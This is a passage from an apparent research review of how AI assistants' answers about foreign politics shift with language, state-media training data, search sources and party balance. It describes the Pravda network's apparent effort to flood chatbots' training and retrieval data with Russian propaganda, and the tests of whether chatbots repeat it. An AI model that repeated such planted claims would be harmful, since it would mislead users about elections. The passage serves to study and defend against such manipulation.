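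Research on domestic politics supports the link between training data and answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stances in three model families' training data with the stances in the models' answers on eight policy issues, and found a correlation of 0.88. Eight issues is a small sample, but the study examined the training data directly, which is impossible with ChatGPT or Claude.

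### Which languages depend most on official text

The 37-country audit leaves out languages that many countries share, such as Arabic and Spanish, so it doesn't measure how exposed their speakers are. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much of the web text in each language comes from outlets that governments own, run or fund. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, extracted from FineWeb, a public collection of training data. They labeled each outlet using the State Media Monitor, a database that separates state-controlled media from public broadcasters with editorial independence.

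| Language | Share of web text from government-owned or government-funded outlets | Part of that share from state-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

A large share is not a problem in itself, since Norwegian and Hausa get theirs almost entirely from independent public broadcasters. But an assistant answering in Serbian or Khmer learned a good part of its political vocabulary from government-controlled outlets. In Turkish the share is 3.4%, mostly from state-controlled outlets. The share is lower in Russian (1.0%) and Chinese (0.2%) because those languages have so much other text.

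The figure for Chinese is lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere, which made up most of their matches. The shares in the table therefore probably understate how much official wording a model learns. Li and colleagues also warn that their count misses countries whose state media are mostly radio and television. India is one of them, so the data provide little information about what the shopkeeper's assistant learned in Hindi.

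Government-owned and government-funded outlets supplied only 0.2–0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, but the state-controlled share of those outlets' pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share grew in 2016 because state-controlled outlets more than doubled their pages. It jumped in late 2024 because independent broadcasters began to opt out of crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, and their page count fell several-fold. Part of the rise also depends on the labels. The researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year, and the State Media Monitor had just moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to state-controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share still rose from 33% to 82%.

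### What the search step brings in

A search can reach outlets that the government doesn't control and so correct what a model learned from official text, but it can also bring in more official text. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), many prominent Western outlets charge for their articles, and most major ones block AI companies' crawlers. State media are free to read, so assistants often cite them instead.

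Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, matched a database of news outlets and their owners with AI Search Arena, a collection of real users' questions to search-enabled versions of Gemini, Perplexity and GPT-4o. About 40% of the questions were not in English. Among citations of a country's own outlets, state-controlled outlets received 16.7% when users asked in the national language and 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference. Chinese state-controlled outlets received 2.5 times as many citations in answers to Mandarin questions as in answers to English ones, and Russian outlets received 5.3 times as many in answers to Russian questions.

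State-controlled outlets also received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with similar numbers of visitors. The gap came from the commercial outlets, whose share of citations was only 0.61 times their share of traffic. For state-controlled outlets, the two shares were almost equal (a ratio of 1.01). If paywalls and blocked crawlers explain the commercial outlets' shortfall, as FDD's account suggests, the gap could arise without assistants having any preference for state media.

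These results are tentative. They come from 2,961 citations in 16 countries, and in a separate comparison of ten countries one by one, the excess citations of state-controlled outlets were not statistically significant. Carragher and Carley treat their findings on AI as hypotheses for later work. The 1.65 figure also describes people asking about whatever they wanted to know in the language of the country where they live, not specifically about a foreign election. In a separate set of English questions covering 26 countries, the researchers found no sign that any of five assistants favored state-controlled outlets.

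Li and colleagues tested how models answer when they are given mostly such pages. They asked four older models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command R and Llama 3.1 8B, which country each of 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, belongs to. The 720 questions were in the languages of the countries that claim the territories. In some runs, the models were given only state media articles from the country whose language the question was in. In others, they were given a mixture from all the claimants.

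Articles from one country's media moved answers toward that country's territorial claim. Articles that governments publish in English, mainly for foreigners, had a stronger effect than articles in the country's own language. Mixing the claimants' articles made every model's answers more alike across languages, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of accuracy. That standard favors models that search Wikipedia, and Wikipedia's answer is not obviously right for a disputed territory. Still, the test shows that a government's articles alone can lead a model to adopt that government's position.

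English articles from state outlets matter for foreign elections because governments use them to comment on other countries. Li and colleagues collected English-language articles on many subjects from state-controlled media, 215,984 from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. The Russian articles covered international affairs broadly, while the Ukrainian ones were mostly about Ukraine. Russian articles said that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian ones said that Russia "annexed" it. An assistant that picks sources by their number would find far more of the Russian articles.

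### Answers about Iran in Persian

A government that controls its country's press does not always control AI assistants' answers in the country's language. Iran's government censors the press in a country where tens of millions of people speak Persian, but foreign governments fund several large Persian news services. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* reports a test on August 14, 2026, in which researchers put 36 Persian and 12 English questions about Iran to seven models, running each twice. The topics included the nuclear program and the Green Movement, the protests that followed the disputed 2009 presidential election.

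When all the models used the same search index, 31–33% of each model's citations went to outlets funded by foreign governments, such as BBC Persian, Radio Farda and Deutsche Welle, and less than 16% went to sources linked to the Iranian state, including licensed newspapers. Across answers using this index and answers using the models' own search, only 7.6% followed the Iranian government's line, and most of those responded to questions that already used its vocabulary. Foreign outlets in Google's results similarly broke the Belarusian government's control of the news in 2020.

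Whether a reader should welcome this depends partly on how one classifies the foreign outlets. The BBC and Deutsche Welle have editorial independence, but Radio Farda belongs to Radio Free Europe, which the State Media Monitor now labels state-controlled. Gazzetta classifies outlets only by who funds them, regardless of editorial independence. On that basis, a Persian speaker gets much of the news from outlets funded by governments that have disputes with Iran, even if the journalists do honest work.

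The study also shows that the choice of search engine affects the answers. When all seven models searched the same index, their average scores for how far they challenged the Iranian government differed by only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 3. When five of them used their own search, the scores differed by 0.20. The models were also less likely to search when asked in Persian. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched for 21% of the Persian questions and 54% of comparable English ones, so most of its Persian answers came from its training data, with no search results to offset any official text it had learned. These numbers come from one day, and a Claude model scored the answers although Claude was among the models tested. When the researchers repeated the questions, the score changed for 4–21% of them, depending on the model.

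An earlier version of the same study drew conclusions about which sources the Chinese model DeepSeek chose. The researchers withdrew those claims after learning that the service they used had sent DeepSeek's searches to an American index without notice. Ordinary users are even less likely to know which index is behind an answer.

### English-language accounts of other countries

For most foreign elections, an English-language account is more likely to dominate than the subject country's official one. Assistants already cite mostly English-language sites, including for questions in Hindi. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same imbalance appears when models answer without searching. They asked 27 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, to write about 155 topics, most of them historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They broke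 the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning.

For eight countries, researchers checked which of the models' claims also appear in the English Wikipedia article on the topic and which appear in the article in the country's own language. The claims reflected the English article significantly more in five countries and the local-language article significantly more in none. Someone who asks about a Brazilian president in English is therefore likely to get the facts that English-language writers chose to record, and may miss the ones that matter most to Brazilians.

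Two features of the study limit how far this finding applies to the teacher and the shopkeeper. All the prompts were in English, so an English slant is less surprising than it would be in answers to Turkish or Hindi prompts. The study also covered only topics with a reasonably good English Wikipedia article, which leaves out local figures who may appear only in the local press. Including them might have widened the gap, or might have shown that the models knew nothing about them in any language.

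Wright and colleagues also measured how varied the claims were. Their measure comes from ecology, where researchers use it to count species:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. If a model makes four different claims about a president equally often, the diversity is 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and the other three 10% each, the diversity falls to about 2.6, because most readers will see the same claim. A model that mentions only a president's corruption trial scores low even if everything it says is accurate.

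By this measure, the models' claims have become more varied since late 2022, except in the Chinese Qwen family. This overall trend contradicts the common fear that AI narrows what people read. But the top 40 pages of a Google search still scored at least 18.7% higher than GPT-5, the most varied model. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more. Letting a model read search results made its claims more varied, especially on topics from the United States, and countries gained more when the search results themselves were more varied. The researchers ran the searches for the American region, so a search from Brazil might have helped more with Brazilian topics.

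Favoring official text in the language of the question corresponds to the information cocoon that Sharma and colleagues described, and favoring English corresponds to the cultural dominance they described. The same assistant can do both. For the teacher and the shopkeeper, who are asking about Brazil, official text in their own languages is probably the smaller concern. The account they get depends more on whether anyone translated, cited or reported what Brazilians wrote.

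### The Pravda network

The Chinese articles that Waight and colleagues traced were written for Chinese readers, and their effect on models was probably unintended. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers write that they have no evidence that governments have tried to influence models on purpose, but expect them to. Some observers think Russia already has.

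In February 2024 a French government agency, VIGINUM, exposed a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Most researchers call it the Pravda network. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network has about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites contain almost no original writing and copy Russian state media, officials and friendly influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of the sites are in Russian and have web addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine.

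The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded in February 2025 that the network's real audience was AI, since few people seem to read its sites. It called the tactic "LLM grooming". A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's description of the network's aim as "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots.

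Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubt this. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that mentioned a false claim only to warn against it. On April 22, 2025, they ran their own test with ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot 13 English questions, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and collected 416 answers.

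Of these answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot. Only four of the 34 used the site to support the claim. Most of the others cautioned that the claim was unverified or disputed, although about a third of them presented the Pravda version as one side of "conflicting reports". All 34 answered very specific questions on subjects that almost nobody else had written about, such as a biological laboratory in Armenia. No answer cited a Pravda site when the question was about a famous false claim that journalists had already debunked.

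The researchers conclude that the cause is a "data void", a subject that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot searching for information on such a subject finds the Pravda page because there is little else. If that is right, users would rarely see the network's claims, since most people don't ask such narrow questions.

Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they can't rule out other causes. The test also can't show how the network affects training data, because the chatbots could search the web and all the questions were in English. A few million Russian articles make little difference to English training data, but a few thousand might matter in a language with little text. The network publishes in many languages, and neither group tested whether answers in the smaller languages are worse.

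The two explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe sites until AI systems that summarize the web repeat it, and how flooding and gaps in coverage make each other more effective. A propagandist who wants to be cited does best to write about subjects that few others cover, which include many foreign elections. A Russian story about a rigged vote in a French presidential election will compete with thousands of reports, but the same story about a regional vote in Moldova may be the only one that a search in Hindi returns. If the Pravda network influences answers anywhere, it probably does so on subjects with this little coverage, and audits that use English questions about Ukraine won't detect it.

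### Removing text and adding text

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If flooding is the problem, developers could remove the text responsible, but doing so would not make up for a lack of good sources.

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde filtered the training data for an open model covering 34 European languages. Tilde first excluded websites on public and private blacklists, including Russian outlets under European Union sanctions and the Pravda network. It regards this as a legal duty rather than an editorial choice. It still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian documents. It then used a program to sort these documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian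 documents.

This second step is a political choice in a way that the first is not. Filtering by topic deletes criticism of propaganda along with the propaganda itself, including Russian exiles' reporting on the war and Russian historians' work on Stalin. Bergmanis and colleagues applied the filter to Russian alone. They justify this by citing the scale of Russia's state-sponsored manipulation of the web and pointing out that most Russian-language pages come from within Russia's jurisdiction. Both points are true, but they could also justify filtering Chinese, Persian or Turkish. A developer who did so would have to decide which governments' media to exclude and which of their critics to trust, and the State Media Monitor's new label for Radio Free Europe shows how quickly such judgments can change.

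The filter's effect on answers is unknown, since the researchers tested grammar, comprehension and translation but not how the model describes politics. It may not remove the official version completely, because blocking official websites would miss most of the copied text that Waight and colleagues found. It may also move the model toward another account. A Russian speaker in Riga who asks this model about an election in Georgia will get an answer that draws less on Russian-language writing about Georgia and more on Latvian, German or English writing. That may well be an improvement, but the answer will still be slanted, in a way the reader can no longer recognize.

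Filtering out the influence of particular text after training is harder still. Waight and colleagues cite evidence that developers can't easily do this without damaging the model. A company could instead make answers match across languages, for example by translating every question into English before answering. Waight and colleagues think this would hide the influence without removing it. It would also give every user the account that English-language writers prefer.

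The alternative is to add text. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search engines work with news organizations to fill data voids and warn users about subjects with few reliable sources. They also want more support for journalism on neglected subjects, which is slower and needs money that AI companies could provide. FDD says that the leading companies do not pay for access to news sites, which block their crawlers in response. Publishers have good reasons to protect their work, but as independent broadcasters withdrew from the English crawls, state-controlled outlets came to supply almost all the remaining text from government-funded media.

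Searching sources from several sides is the easiest addition, and Li and colleagues' territorial test suggests that it makes answers in different languages more alike. But it does not settle how a model should handle sources that disagree. For an election, mixing government and opposition media may give a fairer picture than either alone, or it may present a well-documented fraud as a matter of opinion. For the shopkeeper in Delhi, adding a foreign government's version of the Brazilian vote would help only if the answer made clear whose version it was.

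## Whether the balance between parties and positions changes with the language

An answer may make clear whose account it gives and still treat one side better. An assistant is even-handed if it holds competing parties, candidates and positions to the same standard, and it may do this in some languages but not others. Researchers have tested balance on policy issues such as immigration, on parties, and on named politicians. Most of the evidence concerns policy issues, although someone asking about an election in Brazil will usually want to know about a party or a candidate.

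### Two ways to measure balance

A paired-prompt test gives a model matched requests from opposing political sides and grades whether it serves both equally well. A researcher might ask for an article in favor of new environmental rules and then for one against them. In the version that Anthropic published in 2025 and uses to score its own models, a second language model reads both exchanges and judges whether the assistant was more willing to help one side or equally willing to help both. Refusing both requests counts as equal treatment. The judge must also consider quality, such as how much evidence each article offers and whether it would convince a reader, so a strong article for one side and a weak one for the other can count as uneven. Two other ratings, each from 1 to 5, record how far the model complied with a request and how much it hedged, for example by adding counterarguments.

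The test is practical because nobody has to decide which position on environmental rules is right. But it depends on the two requests mirroring each other, and it covers only people who want an argument for one side. It doesn't cover neutral questions, such as when the teacher in Ankara asks what a Brazilian candidate stands for.

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, measured the balance of neutral text. They asked a model to write ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, all in the same language. The passages for and against mark the two ends of a scale, and the "neutral point" is where the neutral passages fall between them.

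To locate it, the researchers first used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the passages for the position from those against it. For each neutral passage, the classifier gives a probability p that it belongs with the passages in favor:

score = 2p − 1

A passage that the classifier rates as equally close to both sides has a p of 0.5 and scores 0. If p is 0.7, the score is 0.4, so the passage leans toward the case in favor. The researchers scored passages with three embedding models, put the results on a common scale and averaged them.

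Since the model writes both ends of the scale, nobody has to define a balanced text on immigration in advance. But the ends can differ between languages. If a model writes an unusually mild case against immigration in Hindi, its neutral Hindi text may look closer to that case than an equivalent Turkish text would to the Turkish case. A shift in the neutral point between languages therefore shows that the relation between the three kinds of text has changed, but not which of them changed.

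### Fourteen issues in sixteen languages

Amayuelas and colleagues applied the method to 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, which produced about 74,000 passages. The models came from nine developers in five countries and included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large. The languages included Turkish, Hindi and Portuguese, and the topics included democracy, gender and public transport. No topic was a party or a politician, though some prompts about democracy asked for a focus on elections.

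The table shows where the variation in the neutral passages' scores came from.

| Source of variation | Share of all variation | Share of systematic variation |
|---|---|---|
| Differences among the ten passages by one model, in one language, on one topic | 88.0% | |
| Language alone | 1.0% | 8% |
| Language in combination with topic | 6.4% | 54% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Anything involving the choice of model | 1.4% | 12% |

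Leaving aside differences among the ten passages, language accounts for 62% of the remaining variation in scores and the choice of model for 12%. On all 14 topics, scores varied more between languages than between models.

The researchers attribute the 88% to the wording of the requests. Each of the ten passages answered a differently worded request, such as one for a news article about climate change or a summary of the main arguments on it, and the share barely changed when the researchers regenerated the neutral passages of five models with random variation switched off. Their explanation seems right for a good part of the 88%, but differences in wording that affected all the models alike explain at most 45% of it. Some of the rest is probably measurement error, because the classifier places single passages only roughly. One passage is therefore weak evidence of a model's lean. Someone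 who asks twice in Turkish, in different words, may get texts that differ more in their lean than a typical Turkish and a typical Hindi answer.

No language leaned the same way on every topic. On democracy, the neutral text in Arabic was closest to the case for democratic governance and the one in Japanese was closest to the case against it. The gap between them, 1.67 points, was the widest in the study. Turkish and Hindi were almost level on democracy, at 0.14 and 0.04, but much further apart on gender, at 0.23 and −0.57. A company therefore can't correct its Hindi answers by shifting them all in one direction.

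The pattern was similar across models. The researchers predicted each model's results from the average of the other ten, and the predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.61 on average. They estimate that the correlation would be about 0.9 without the noise from having only ten passages per case. So a user who suspects that an assistant leans in one language would gain little by switching to another company's assistant.

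All the models may also have shifted together because they received the same translated prompts. Amayuelas and colleagues built the prompts from phrases that Claude Opus 4.7 had translated once into each language, and they state that they can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of these particular translations. Separate programs rated about 89% of the 1,770 phrases fully equivalent to the English. The doubtful ones were mostly words such as "supporting" or "concerning", which specify the stance the model should take. The judge model flagged 29 of the 225 words of this kind as possibly having the wrong polarity, meaning that a word for "against" could read as favorable or neutral.

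To see how much word choice could matter, the researchers compared neutral prompts that differed only in one word, such as "about" or "regarding". Changing the word moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Careless translation would have to move the neutral point considerably more than swapping synonyms does to explain the whole language effect, but it could explain part of it. A second, independent translation would settle the question, but the study doesn't have one.

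The check against human readers was also small. Three people rated passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian, and their ratings of single passages correlated with the classifier's scores at 0.31 to 0.37. The two who read English agreed with each other at 0.64. Averages for a whole topic matched the classifier's scores better, at 0.51 to 0.77. Nobody rated the Turkish or Hindi passages.

A paired-prompt test also used the same passages. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded 12,318 pairs and found 14.5% of them uneven. Only 60% to 75% of pairs were even on gender, immigration and climate change, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. In uneven pairs, the side in favor was treated better 11.5 times as often as the side against, and the direction was the same in all 11 models. On the three least even topics, the models argued more readily for gender equality, immigration and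 environmental policies than against them. In all 16 languages, the models also hedged more when arguing against a position than for one, and this gap was largest in English and German and smallest in Swahili and Japanese.

The 14.5% figure depends on which model judges the pairs. On a smaller set, a judge model from OpenAI rated under 3% of pairs uneven, while Gemini rated 14% uneven. The researchers checked 12 of the disputed cases by hand and agreed with Gemini in 11, because the model being tested had dodged one of the two requests, for example by listing the arguments it was supposed to make and then rebutting each. All the judges agreed on which topics did worst and on the direction of the unevenness.

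It's less clear that the supporting and opposing requests were always fair counterparts. One of the five templates reads "Prepare a report", followed by a word for the stance and then the topic. For climate change, this produces a request for a report supporting or opposing climate change, and neither is a side that anyone takes in an election. For gender, it produces a request for a report against gender equality, which is more extreme than what most parties that criticize gender policies would say. Some of the imbalance on these topics may come from such requests rather than from a bias against a real political camp.

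### Swiss votes in four languages

A test with official translations avoids part of this problem. The Swiss vote on federal proposals several times a year, and the government sends them a booklet explaining each one in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) asked nine models to vote in all four languages on the 48 federal votes held from March 2021 to March 2026. In the main test, each model received only the booklet's summary and could answer only yes or no. This test also covers issues, but concrete ones from voters' own national ballots.

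The table shows how often each model voted yes in each language and the share of votes on which it gave the same answer in every language. Refusals don't count against consistency.

| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
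| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.4 changed its vote with the language on one of 48 proposals, and Mistral Large did so on half of them. Llama voted yes on nearly everything in Italian. Only Llama's and Mistral's differences were large enough to rule out chance. Mistral's 82% in Romansh is shaky because the model refused 42% of the Romansh questions, leaving about 28 answers.

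The ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is missing from the table because it refused 98% of the German questions. It refused only 54% in Romansh, and 13% in German when Barmettler supplied the whole booklet. Grok refused more often when given more text, especially in French. A Swiss citizen could get an answer in one national language and none in another, and a measure that leaves out refusals does not show this difference.

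Memorization could also explain GPT-5.4's high score. Its votes matched the actual results on 47 of the 48 proposals, and Barmettler acknowledges that it may have memorized the outcomes from its training data. A model that has memorized how the Swiss voted will give the same answer in every language, whether or not it treats the proposals evenhandedly. Barmettler found no significant difference between votes held before and after the models' release, but only two models had at least eight later votes, and GPT-5.4 was not one of them.

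### How both results can hold

Amayuelas and colleagues found that language matters more than the choice of model, while the Swiss study found that some models hardly react to language at all. The two studies measured different things. A yes-or-no vote changes only when a model's view crosses from one side to the other. Suppose one model's view of a proposal scores 0.6 in German and 0.2 in Italian on a scale where anything above zero is a yes. It votes yes both times and counts as consistent. A model that scores 0.1 in German and −0.1 in Italian changes its vote and counts as inconsistent, although its view moved only half as far.

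The models' results fit this explanation. In the test of neutral text, language explained almost the same share of the variation for Mistral Large (7.2%) and GPT-5.4 mini (7.3%). In the Swiss votes, however, Mistral Large was the least consistent model and the full-size GPT-5.4 the most consistent. The comparison is rough because the two studies didn't use exactly the same model versions, but it suggests that a model's consistency when voting is a poor guide to its consistency when writing prose.

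The neutral point also removes some of the differences between models, because it compares each model's neutral text with the cases that the same model wrote. When the models had to vote on the Swiss proposals in German, Grok voted yes on 6% and Llama on 65%. Two models that differ this much could still place their neutral text at the same point between their own two poles, so the 12% for the choice of model doesn't mean that all assistants have the same politics.

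The studies also used different materials. Barmettler gave the models a specific text to judge, and three of the four languages are closely related, whereas Amayuelas and colleagues gave no source text and chose languages from nine families. Someone who asks an assistant what the parties in a foreign election disagree about gets an answer in prose, often in a language very different from that country's. The neutral-point results are probably closer to that person's experience, even if the measure is cruder.

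### What questionnaires find

Most research on language and political balance uses questionnaires made for people, which cover issues, usually in very general terms. The most common, the Political Compass, has 62 statements and places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used it in 33 languages and found that models answered identical statements differently depending on the language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested how reliable such differences are by giving the questionnaire to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times each. All five models were on the economic left in every language, but their order changed. Of the ten pairs of models, four or five were in the opposite order in Spanish or French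 compared with English, including some pairs that were almost level.

They then repeated the test with fresh machine translations, a check that *Clash of Languages* lacks, and 12 of the 13 shifts that had seemed robust remained. Rewording the statements changed the results more. With the official wording, GPT-3.5 was about two points further right on the economic axis in Spanish than in English, but the difference vanished with paraphrased statements. Another political test produced shifts in different models and sometimes in the opposite direction. Differences between languages appeared every time, but their size and direction depended on the questions.

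*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) reports hardly any difference between languages. The researchers used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which are close to what parties argue about in a campaign. Of the 15 models they tested, they kept the six whose answers didn't change too much with the wording. These six showed no significant overall difference across English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, though they supported environmental protection more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. The researchers then trained two models on English party manifestos to make them lean left or right, and the answers moved by nearly the same amount in all five languages. The models are mostly small, the newest are from 2024, and the languages are all Western European, so the result may not hold for larger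 or newer models, or for languages such as Turkish or Hindi.

Screening out the unsteady models may explain part of the disagreement. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass to eight open models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Instruction wording, answer format and language all moved the results considerably. A model that always picks the first option on the list, whatever the statement, scores more than four points toward the authoritarian end, so a bad answering habit can look like a political view. The researchers conclude that the differences between languages come from drift in the measurement, not from a separate way of reasoning in each culture.

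That fits what others found when they compared models with speakers. German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland often vote differently, but the models' answers on the same proposals did not differ between German and French. Amayuelas and colleagues found no match between their neutral points and the World Values Survey, and Weeber and colleagues found none with European opinion surveys. The first two comparisons were too small to rule out a weak link. Still, there is little support for the idea that an assistant leans differently in Hindi because it has picked up the views of Hindi speakers.

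### Parties

The Swiss study also compared the models with parties, and the result depended on the kind of question. On Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application that asks general policy questions, models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens. On the 48 actual proposals, most models agreed more with two parties of the center and center-right, Die Mitte and the FDP. Barmettler explains that left-wing parties tend to recommend voting yes on changes, while some models reject many changes when given the details, whether the proposal comes from the left or the right. Grok and Mistral voted no on most proposals from both sides. These party comparisons show how much a measured lean can vary with the kind of question, but they used only German, so they don't show whether it changes with the language.

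For someone following a foreign election, whether a model describes a party fairly matters more than whether it agrees with that party. Peters and colleagues tested models on the 2025 German and Dutch elections and found that they give worse answers when the passages they read are vague or contradictory. They scored the answers for accuracy, impartiality and certainty, which together make up a standard they call "epistemic modesty". They derive this standard from the idea that citizens should be able to form and revise their own political beliefs. Impartiality here includes neither sharpening nor softening a party's language, and the right degree of certainty requires saying when the evidence is missing or unclear.

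The researchers split the criteria into 13 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer softens the party's rhetoric, and had three other language models answer them by majority vote. They also required even-handedness, meaning a model should do equally well for every party and in every language. On the German election, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.8% overall, GPT-5.4 91.3% and Qwen3.6 Flash 86.6%.

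When the models had a clear passage, they scored almost the same on every party, from 94% to 99%. The gaps were larger when the evidence was poor. Without any passage, Qwen scored 28 points lower on the far-left Die Linke than on the other parties, because it tended to answer from memory instead of leaving the question open. When models received two contradictory passages about newer parties, the German BSW and the Dutch BBB, they often merged them into a compromise that neither passage contained. This is a bad sign for foreign elections, where models have read little about many of the parties.

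It is debatable whether answering from memory is a fault. When the models answered from memory, Claude gave the party's real position 93% of the time and Qwen 79%. A reader abroad may well prefer a probable answer to none. The researchers object that parties change their positions after a model's training ends, and the model will then keep repeating the old ones with the same confidence.

To test whether the party's name caused the differences, the researchers replaced it with a label such as "Party A". In another run, the only change was telling the model to answer in English, while the passage stayed in German or Dutch. That run is close to what happens when a foreigner asks about the election.

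Hiding party names and answering in English mattered most for one error, the softening of political language. With real names and German answers, models toned down some parties more than others, especially Die Linke and the far-right AfD. Hiding the names reduced this, most of all for the AfD, and answering in English substantially narrowed the gaps between parties. In the Dutch election, hiding the names did not have this effect, and the effect of answering in English was half as strong.

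The judges also agreed less on softening than on any other error. Another model had rewritten the parties' passages to a standard length, and strongly worded terms became more than twice as frequent in the process. A model that toned a passage down may therefore have ended up closer to what the party originally wrote. The researchers found no link between how much a passage had been lengthened and how much models softened it, so the rewriting probably doesn't explain the differences between parties.

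In some runs the researchers replaced a party's passage with the position of an opposing party from the other end of the political spectrum. The models mostly reported the false position as faithfully as the true one, though they softened its language more. An assistant's fairness to the parties therefore depends heavily on whether the pages it finds are accurate, and a Turkish speaker who has never heard of the party would have no reason to doubt the answer.

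### Named politicians

In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, published in the Harvard Misinformation Review, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and a Mistral model to rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable) on domestic policy, foreign relations, human rights and the environment. They ran the test from March 3 to 5, 2025. All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy above the midpoint and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump below it. Every model except DeepSeek, which is Chinese, also rated Xi Jinping below the midpoint.

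National loyalty explains little of this. DeepSeek rated Xi and Putin higher than the other models did, but it still rated Macron above Xi. The French model, Mistral, rated Macron no higher than the other models did, and Grok rated Zelenskyy highly although its owner, Elon Musk, was attacking him at the time. The researchers think that models mostly reflect the views in their training data.

They then put the questions to DeepSeek and GPT-4o in English, in the simplified Chinese used in mainland China, and in the traditional Chinese used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Nearly all the ratings differed significantly across the three versions. Both Xi and China were rated higher in Chinese than in English, and GPT-4o rated Biden higher in English than in either Chinese version. This agrees with the finding that answers in the languages of countries with little media freedom tend to favor those in power.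 DeepSeek may also have rules of its own, since the reasoning it wrote before rating Xi included a reminder to avoid commenting on China's domestic policies.

The researchers also tested whether a favorable view of a leader makes a model more likely to agree with false claims about that leader. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o to hold a certain opinion of a leader and asked whether they agreed with false statements about that person, for example that Trump did not lose the 2020 election. The better the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods. The assigned opinion had less effect on their agreement with hostile falsehoods, particularly for GPT-4o, which mostly rejected them whatever its assigned opinion. The test used only one flattering and one hostile claim per leader, so it shows a link in these cases but little about how strong it is in general.

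It is unclear what the ratings mean for ordinary users, since few people ask an assistant to score Putin's human rights record out of five. A low score on that question isn't evidence of unfairness. The difference between languages is more troubling, because Putin's record is the same in Chinese and English. Developers have since replaced these models, only two of which were tested in more than one language.

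None of these studies compared rival candidates in a foreign election. A paired-prompt test could do so quite easily for a run-off, where two candidates seek the same office. A researcher could request the best case for each Brazilian candidate in Turkish and in Hindi and see whether the gap between their grades changes with the language. These requests would mirror each other better than requests for reports for and against climate change do. The grades would still need careful reading, because an honest case for a candidate with a criminal conviction may need a caveat that the rival's does not.

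## What people come to know and believe after asking an assistant

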